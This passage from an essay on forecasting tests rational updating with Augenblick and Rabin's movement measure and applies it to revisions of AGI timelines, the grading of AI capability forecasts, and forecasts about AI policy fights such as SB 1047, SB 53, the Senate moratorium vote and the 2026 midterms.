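For a rational forecaster, the average value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so the expected total movement equals the starting value of p(1 − p).

If an event has a 10% chance and is settled all at once, the forecast rises by 0.9 one time in ten and falls by 0.1 the other nine times. The average squared change is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, or 0.1 × 0.9. If the news arrives in several steps, the squared changes still add up to 0.09 on average.

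Too much movement on average suggests that people overreact to news or neglect base rates. Too little suggests that they underreact or cling to their first view. But the test needs many forecasts. The expected total for a 2% forecast is 0.0196, and these are three ways of getting from 2% to 100%:

| Path | Total movement | Compared with 0.0196 |
|---|---|---|
| One jump | 0.96 | 49 times as much |
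| 2%, 5%, 12%, 100% | 0.78 | 40 times as much |
| 98 steps of one point | 0.0098 | Half as much |

The second path resembles Silver's early forecasts, followed by a jump to certainty. Critics said he moved too slowly, but by this measure he moved far too much, because the final jump outweighs all his other changes. A forecaster who raised the probability one point at a time would appear to have moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests are better at detecting a drift toward one outcome.

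They also show that a steady drift in a forecast can be rational. In their example, a politician wins unless he makes a gaffe before election day. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, and a gaffe would end them. If he wins, his odds will have risen every day without any forecaster making a mistake. So no single path of small movements can prove that a forecaster underreacted.

Silver's increase in Trump's odds from 2% to 12% over 21 weeks would make sense on these terms if he thought Trump had about an 8% chance each week of a collapse that would end his candidacy. Trump would then have had a one-in-six chance of lasting that long. With a weekly risk of 2%, he would have had a 65% chance, so his survival favoured the lower figure by about four to one. Silver could reasonably raise the odds a little each week, but he also needed to reconsider how likely a collapse was.

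The test becomes informative with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Forecasters therefore don't always underreact, and one who resolves to update faster after missing Trump's nomination may already be updating too much.

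### Revisions of AGI dates

AI forecasters often give a date instead of a probability, and there is no similar limit on how much a date can rationally move. Someone who thinks AGI could come in 2027 or 2080 can rationally move their expected date by decades after one piece of news.

Median dates can drift predictably. If AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about 6.6 years away, so the median date moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI. A forecaster can therefore push the date back by up to a year per year and still be consistent, while one who keeps the same date for two years may have become more confident that AGI will come soon.

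The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. That scenario depicted superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which was the most likely single year in their view, though their medians were somewhat later. The group has since moved in both directions:

| Date | What the group reported | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 | Later |
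| February 2026 | Measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace | Slower than forecast |
| April 2026 | The same median moved to mid-2028 | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Dates barely changed | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 | Much earlier |

An automated coder is an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep. A superhuman AI researcher is a company's AI research staff that would outperform the best human researchers working without AI. The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A commenter on a copy of that post, *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), noted that the new dates fell between the group's first dates and its late-2025 dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the 65% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), then raised it to about 75%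 as more data arrived.

The lengthening in 2025 is evidence against a constant drift toward earlier dates. All three revisions in 2026 went the same way, but three moves are too few to show underreaction, and the one in August was tiny. In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that better modelling had made them "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later they were badly surprised. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher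 before 2029. Now all of them thought such a researcher likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They doubted the model, with good reason, because it had given the result less than a 4% chance. But the evidence was an estimate with a wide range. METR would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at 1.3 times, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2.

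Lifland and colleagues also adjusted their model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This discards more than 96% of the simulations and relies on the most extreme ones, which could mislead if the model's structure is wrong. Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several of those methods used Anthropic's reports about its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasters wrote that they could not yet explain why the model had failed.

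Others revised their forecasts in the same month. The forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to a November 2026 report by Nextgov/FCW, *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also from November, he gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. These forecasters were watching the same laboratories in the same months, so their revisions should not count as independent evidence.

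Written forecasts are a better record of past error than changed minds. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared some from 2025 with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
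| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too slow. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the two trends. The midpoint is a sensible forecast if both trends are equally likely, but it will be too high or too low whichever one holds. His misses on the two tests may therefore count as one mistake about the trend. He corrected it by the end of 2025, less than a year later.

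### Forecasters who moved less

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median forecast for full automation was 2040. Erdil has long argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as clever researchers, so adding automated researchers would speed it up less than proportionally.

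The two sides disagree about odds, and 20% is ten times the chance Silver gave Trump. If AI surpasses top experts before 2028, that will favour the AI Futures Project's forecast over Erdil's by at least 1.75 to one. If it doesn't, that will favour Erdil's by at least 1.2 to one. The result in thirteen months will not settle the argument, but it will be better evidence about both forecasts than Trump's defeat would have been about Silver's.

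Erdil's numbers also show why moving a forecast later need not be an admission of error. For simplicity, we can treat his two milestones as one. He thinks there is an 80% chance that no explosion comes before 2029. If none does, his chance of automation by 2040 falls from 50% to 37.5% (30 ÷ 80), and his median moves past 2040, as his present view implies.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly, and think this will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

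New benchmark records therefore do little to refute them. Rapid progress on open-ended work, or large effects on the economy, would be stronger evidence against them. Todd found that revenue had beaten most forecasts, but that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. The people who predicted slow change have so far been right about the economic effects.

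Republican leaders' failure to stop Trump in 2016 is weak evidence against Kapoor and his colleagues, although their argument, like *The Party Decides*, relies on institutions to hold something back. Party leaders had to act together to stop Trump, but organisations can slow the effects of AI without any agreement, by keeping their old habits.

### Overcorrection

Silver's early scepticism about Trump's chances was partly a reaction to the 2012 race, when he criticised experts for being too sure that Herman Cain would lose, and Cain dropped out a month later. In 2016 Silver told readers that he had "over-learned" from this and become the kind of overconfident expert he had criticised. He warned that commentators might overrate the next candidate who resembled Trump.

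The counts of past insurgents show how much one win should matter. The table updates the record of eight failures to include Trump, using the same priors as before:

| Prior | Before Trump, 0 wins in 8 | After Trump, 1 win in 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of succession | 10% | 18% |
| Jeffreys | 5.6% | 15% |
| 1 in 16, weight of 16 cases | 4.2% | 8% |
| 1 in 16, weight of 2 cases | 1.3% | 10% |

A forecaster should take the next such candidate more seriously, but none of these figures makes the candidate a favourite. Forecasters could raise the odds much further in response to polls and endorsements, as they should have done in 2015, but not because they are embarrassed about missing Trump's win.

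Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in experiments and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Silver read too much into Cain's fate, which was weak evidence about how another insurgent would do, and too little into months of consistent polls, which together were strong evidence.

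*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) is a useful corrective for forecasters tempted to believe every bold claim after AI's mathematical breakthroughs in the autumn of 2026. By September it had settled five prominent predictions, of which only Olympiad gold had come true. The four misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five cases chosen for their prominence cannot give a base rate for AI predictions in general, and grading by strict deadlines treats a forecast that was a year early the same as one that was completely wrong. The coding forecast was much closer than its verdict implies, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

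Todd thought company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. He suggested that when they promised something in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to eighteen. This correction is better than either believing the leaders or ignoring them, but Todd made it after a period of unusually fast progress, and the same promises would need more added time if progress slowed.

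## Political reactions to AI so far

Forecasters can check their predictions about AI capabilities against new test results every few weeks. They have had only a handful of outcomes so far to check their predictions about how politicians and voters will respond to AI. In 2015, party insiders and commentators wrongly discounted polls of Republican voters, but forecasters who discounted the polls on AI have been right at least once.

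### California's two safety bills

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and made them liable if their models caused it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it.

People who bet on Newsom's decision argued about reference classes, as forecasters had in 2015. *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, an online discussion from before the decision, starts from a base rate of about 15% for vetoes and explores why the market's estimate was so much higher. One participant replied that the controversy was too unusual for the base rate to help, and put the chance of a veto at 80%. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had denounced the bill, and another participant believed she had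 never before opposed a state bill by a California Democrat. A third, who was betting on a veto, put the chance at 60%.

Someone who starts at a 15% chance of a veto needs strong evidence to reach numbers like these. The starting odds are 15 to 85, so reaching 50% takes evidence about 6 times as common among bills that governors veto as among bills they sign. Reaching 77%, the figure on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* that September, takes evidence 19 times as common. Nobody had counted how often a national leader's opposition comes before a veto, so the factor of 19 was a judgment.

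Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, as traders had predicted. They had set aside the low rate of past vetoes because the bill was unusual. Forecasters had reasoned the same way in 2015, when they wrongly set aside the record of poll leaders because Trump was unusual. Both groups also discounted public opinion. SB 1047 had wide public support, according to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. A forecaster who had learned from Trump's nomination to trust the polls would have expected Newsom to sign.

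Traders then disagreed about what Newsom's veto meant, and his veto message contained support for both readings. In the comments on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, one trader argued that Newsom wanted a broader law, because he warned in the message that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Another argued that he wanted a narrower one, because he also objected there to strict rules for systems that perform only basic functions.

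Wiener's next bill, SB 53, fitted neither of them well. It applied only to the largest developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, and required much less of them than SB 1047 would have. They would have to publish their safety policies and follow them, and the bill protected employees who reported problems. It had no liability rule like the earlier bill's, and legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before the final votes. It also drew on a report that Newsom had commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047.

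In January 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* gave a 51% chance that the state would pass such a law that year. In early September, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer he was about 75% confident that Governor Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of the month. Newsom signed it on September 29, according to Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*. He had until mid-October, and if he had signed two days later, Ball's forecast would have been wrong even though Ball had understood the politics correctly.

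### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed the Republican budget bill by one vote. The bill included a provision, known as the moratorium, that barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, such a bill cannot include provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, decides which provisions violate the Byrd rule.

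Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that many insiders, including Senator John Cornyn and Vice President JD Vance, expected this rule to kill the moratorium. In June the law professor Gabriel Weil said in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* that the parliamentarian would probably reject even a revised version. But Senator Ted Cruz had tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and the parliamentarian let it through. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide of two decades who was lobbying against the provision, said that he and others were "caught off guard".

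These experts had relied on the parliamentarian to block a provision they thought plainly out of bounds, much as readers of *The Party Decides* relied on party leaders. Cornyn and Vance were right that the provision would fail, but it failed for other reasons after the parliamentarian did not block it.

After her ruling, the outcome depended on votes that people could count. If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, opponents needed only four Republicans. Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed a letter asking for its removal, and two more Republican senators had expressed concern. On June 29, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz that shortened the moratorium to five years and was meant to exempt laws protecting children and artists.

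At about this time, the forecasting group Sentinel estimated a 63% chance that some form of moratorium would pass, with its forecasters ranging from 50% to 85% (*Iran ceasefire holding, AI regulation moratorium watered down, US executive power unhobbled*, 2025). A reader commented that only 8 to 25% of amendments pass in the marathon voting session that ends this procedure. On that base rate alone, the moratorium had a 75 to 92% chance of surviving an amendment to remove it. But the reader thought this amendment was likelier to pass than most because Democrats seemed united and Republicans divided. On the Monday, Transformer's weekly briefing said the AI safety movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight".

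Less than 24 hours later, only one senator voted to keep the moratorium. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes what happened in between. LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting the compromise would not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, two well-known conservative activists, reportedly called her office. She abandoned the deal late on Monday. Early on Tuesday, July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

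The 63% forecast was more reasonable than the 99 to 1 vote makes it look, because one senator's change of mind kept the moratorium from passing. After Blackburn left the compromise, Cruz gave up and backed the moratorium's removal himself, so the margin mostly reflects senators joining a side that had already won. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, according to Sentinel Colorado. He has an obvious reason to say so, but Transformer's writer, who welcomed the result, also thought a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would have passed.

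Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* (2025) cites a poll that pointed to the right outcome, with Republican voters opposing the moratorium by 50% to 30%. Forecasters who expected it to pass anyway were discounting the party's own voters, as insiders did in 2015. But the poll does not seem to have changed Blackburn's mind. Accounts of that weekend attribute the change to a legal analysis and a few phone calls, neither of which a forecaster could have predicted from even perfect polling.

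Good Judgment Open and Metaculus also ran questions on the moratorium. The figures they now display, 3% and 0.1%, date from after the vote, so they are not evidence of what anyone expected beforehand.

### The midterms and the president's change of tone

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited money, had spent $250 million on behalf of the cryptocurrency and AI industries. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that by the next morning their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Public First, a group that favours regulation, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general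 election bet lost in South Carolina*).

There is no dated forecast of AI's influence on the midterms to compare with this result. Spending can't substitute for a forecast, because donors deliberately put money into close races and may expect to lose about half of them. A group with even odds in each of twelve independent races would win three or fewer about 7% of the time. That figure overstates how surprising the losses were, because the races were not independent. Most of the Republicans whom the AI groups backed lost, in a year when Democrats did well nationally, so the nine defeats may largely reflect one national swing.

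The industries' own figures are even less useful. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), a spokesman for Fairshake, the main crypto network, claims that it backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of 18 competitive ones. If it had picked a candidate by coin toss in each of those 18, it would still have expected to win 90% of the total. A forecaster can likewise build an impressive record by answering mostly easy questions.

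Ohio's Senate races are a better test, because the industry opposed the same candidate twice. When Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake quickly claimed credit. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, and he won. White notes that Fairshake has said much less about that result. If the money had been decisive in 2024, it should have done more in 2026. Two races are not many, but they are enough to cast doubt on Fairshake's claim.

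President Trump's views on AI also moved that autumn. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). There is no dated forecast of this shift either. A September prediction that Trump would accept limits on AI could be judged right based on the Reuters report or wrong based on the Bloomberg report.

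### Polls on an issue and polls on a candidate

The latest polling on AI comes from the midterms and is mostly about data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities of voters, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed having one built in their community. More than half called data centres a major factor in their vote. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes the Democrats' victories partly to this opposition.

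Sceptics object that the public's support for restricting AI is broad but low in priority. The same CBS polls partly support this. Data centres were not the most important issue, and most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted Republican. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports NBC exit polls in which voters cared most about the economy and strongly preferred Democrats on it and on almost every other issue. Democrats would probably have done well even if nobody had mentioned AI. Still, an issue that more than half of voters call a major factor is no longer minor, even if some of them were justifying a choice they had already made.

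A poll on a candidate asks people about the decision that settles the outcome. Trump's 41% in January 2016 only had to turn into votes, though Tuchfarber worried that it might not. Opposition to data centres in an issue poll has to go through more steps before it changes policy. Voters have to care enough to change their vote, candidates have to notice, and the winners have to write a law that does what those voters wanted.

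Suppose 70% of voters favour regulating AI and 30% oppose it, but only 2% of the supporters would switch their vote over it, compared with 10% of the opponents. A politician who regulates AI then gains 1.4% of the electorate and loses 3%. Regulation becomes the safer choice only if more than 4.3% of the supporters would switch. A poll that measures only support for regulation doesn't show whether that many would.

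Money can also affect how politicians respond to AI. In the debate over SB 53, Jim Steyer, who founded the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said of Newsom, "He needs money from the tech industry." Newsom signed the bill anyway, but by then it required far less of the industry than SB 1047 had.

Laws on AI also tend not to address what voters worry about. Ball told Transformer that he did not think SB 53 would ease people's concerns, since the average American was not asking companies to disclose how they reduce biological risks. According to Transformer, people worried more about losing their jobs and about chatbots that help teenagers take their own lives. Blackburn abandoned the moratorium deal over concerns about children and artists, so Transformer's writer called the vote a victory for opponents of the tech industry more than for AI safety.

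The gap between opinion and law is widest for data centres. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt all new AI data centres until Congress passed wider AI legislation. Traders on Manifold's *Will the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S.4214) pass Congress* (2026) gave it an 8% chance of passing by the end of this Congress, in early January 2027. Only a handful of people had traded, but the estimate is sensible, because people who oppose a data centre near their homes don't necessarily support a national ban.

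### Few cases, vague outcomes and no trend

Four of these political forecasts have both a date and a probability, so they can go into a table with their Brier scores:

| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% that Newsom vetoes SB 1047 (Manifold) | September 2024 | He vetoed it | 0.05 |
| 51% that California enacts an AI safety law in 2025 (Manifold) | January 2025 | It did | 0.24 |
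| 75% that Newsom signs SB 53 by the end of September (Ball) | Early September 2025 | He did | 0.06 |
| 63% that some AI moratorium passes (Sentinel) | Late June 2025 | The Senate removed it | 0.40 |

The four forecasts have an average score of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. This is only weak evidence of skill, because three of the four were on the right side of 50%, one of them by a single point. A forecaster who picks the right side 75% of the time would get exactly three of four right 42% of the time, and someone flipping a coin would do so 25% of the time. The result is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely with that level of skill as with luck. Two of the forecasts were also about the same law, so they are not fully independent.

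Forecasters can fit a trend to METR's estimates of capabilities for dozens of AI systems, but they have no comparable trend for political reactions. They could plot the number of AI laws passed each year, but SB 53 and a law as strict as SB 1047 would each count as one, so the count could rise while laws got weaker. The count would also leave out SB 1047 itself because it was vetoed, even though the veto set off the work that led to SB 53.

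Forecasters also struggle to say what they are forecasting. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise would have lasted five years and bound only states that accepted new broadband money. Three question writers had different ideas of what a moratorium was, so its passage would have had different effects on their questions:

| Question | What counted | If the compromise had passed |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) | Any length, including one tied to federal money | Yes |
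| Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) | Five years or more | Probably yes |
| Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) | An effective ten-year ban | Probably no |

The creator of the Manifold question clarified its rules five times between June 16 and June 27. In one clarification, the creator wrote that a penalty of $500 million per state would not count as a ban, while one of $40 billion might. On July 1, after the Senate removed the provision, the creator withdrew the question's result and was still working out how to settle it.

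Another Manifold question, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, is about *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Traders gave it 38% in November 2025 and 24% in March 2026. Most of the drop reflects the shorter time remaining rather than a loss of confidence. At a constant chance per month, 38% over fourteen months becomes about 29% when ten months remain, so news is needed to explain only the other five points.

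On December 11, 2025, the White House ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to State of AI, whose 2025 report had predicted a constitutional clash. The order does not count as preemption on Manifold because it is not a law. A trader could therefore win a bet against preemption without having foreseen a federal campaign against state AI laws.

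### Forecasts that change the outcome

A political forecast can also be *self-defeating*, because the people who decide the outcome can read it and change their behaviour in ways that make it false. In February 2016, two writers suggested that this had happened with forecasts about Trump.

In 2015, analysts said Trump could not win because Republican leaders would stop him. Political scientist Dan Drezner, quoted in The American Conservative's *How the GOP Failed to Stop Trump*, hypothesized that those leaders had read the analysts and "concluded that they did not need to do anything". Matt Yglesias of Vox made a similar argument, which Noel includes in his slides. Yglesias doubted that many people had read *The Party Decides* closely, but thought its reputation had kept Republicans calm when the theory required "a little Trump panic" to come true.

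The American Conservative observed that almost all of Trump's rivals had planned on his imploding or quitting and spent their efforts attacking one another, which is consistent with the forecasts having influenced them. But they would have had a reason not to attack Trump even if nobody had published a forecast. Attacking him would have hurt the candidate who did it and helped every other candidate, so each of them was better off if somebody else did it.

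Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. In 2014, before there were any forecasts about Trump, Steger predicted that Republican leaders would not unite. Fewer Republicans in Congress had endorsed anyone before Iowa in 2012 than in 2016. And the leaders still failed to unite in March 2016, when Trump was the clear favourite in the markets and the forecasts could not have reassured anyone. Complacency probably delayed them somewhat in the autumn of 2015, but the party's divisions explain more of what happened.

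The 2020 Democratic race is the best evidence for Yglesias's side. Party leaders rallied behind Joe Biden around the South Carolina primary, after Sanders had done well in the early contests, so alarm can produce the unity the theory predicts. Silver calls 2020 a very good year for the theory, but leaves open whether Republicans could have stopped Trump the same way.

To see how such a response affects a forecaster, suppose again that Trump had a 2% chance if party leaders united against him and a 25% chance if they did not, and that leaders were more likely to unite when the published forecast was higher.

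| Published forecast | Chance that leaders unite | Trump's real chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 23% |
| 13.5% | 50% | 13.5% |
| 25% | 90% | 4% |

If party leaders react to forecasts, publishing a 2% chance for Trump makes him a serious contender, and publishing 25% makes him a long shot. Only a forecast of 13.5% stays accurate after everyone has read it. If the leaders ignore forecasts and have a 20% chance of uniting, Trump's chance is about 20% whatever the forecast, and publishing a forecast doesn't make it less accurate. Steger's evidence suggests that 2016 was closer to this second case.

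The fight over the moratorium had a little of both. Its opponents had trusted the Byrd rule, and Van Beek said he had not expected to fight this battle so early. This resembles the complacency Drezner described, except that they relied on the parliamentarian rather than the party. But when passage looked likely, Axios (2025) reports, campaigners seized on the loophole in the Blackburn deal, and the moratorium did not pass. They were reacting to the deal itself, and there is no sign that any of them acted because of a published probability.

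Public figures have used forecasts of rapid AI progress to argue both for government action and for caution about regulating. In June 2025, Sanders cited a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and demanded that workers share in the gains. That same month, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that AI was progressing so fast that it could overtake any detailed, multi-year process of writing rules.

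If legislators respond to Amodei's warning and the jobs survive, nobody will be able to tell from the outcome whether the forecast was wrong or helped save them. Investors who believe a forecast of fast progress also pay for more computing power, which makes fast progress more likely. Over several years, predictions can therefore affect even test scores, though nobody can raise next month's score by forecasting it.

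Firms that expect regulation spend money to prevent it, and the spending can provoke voters. Two new super PACs opposed to AI regulation appeared in August 2025, while SB 53 was moving through the legislature. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by October 2026 the industry's groups were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. Transformer's writer had anticipated something like this in June 2025, wondering whether lawmakers would regret proposing the moratorium because of the coalitions it was creating. The remark was dated but gave no probability, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

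People sometimes promote a forecast to influence what others do. A consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that tech companies had first wanted preemption as a deterrent, because state lawmakers who expected Congress to override their AI bills might not bother to pass any. New York's lawmakers were apparently not deterred. In June 2025, with the moratorium still before the Senate, both chambers passed an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, by large bipartisan majorities.
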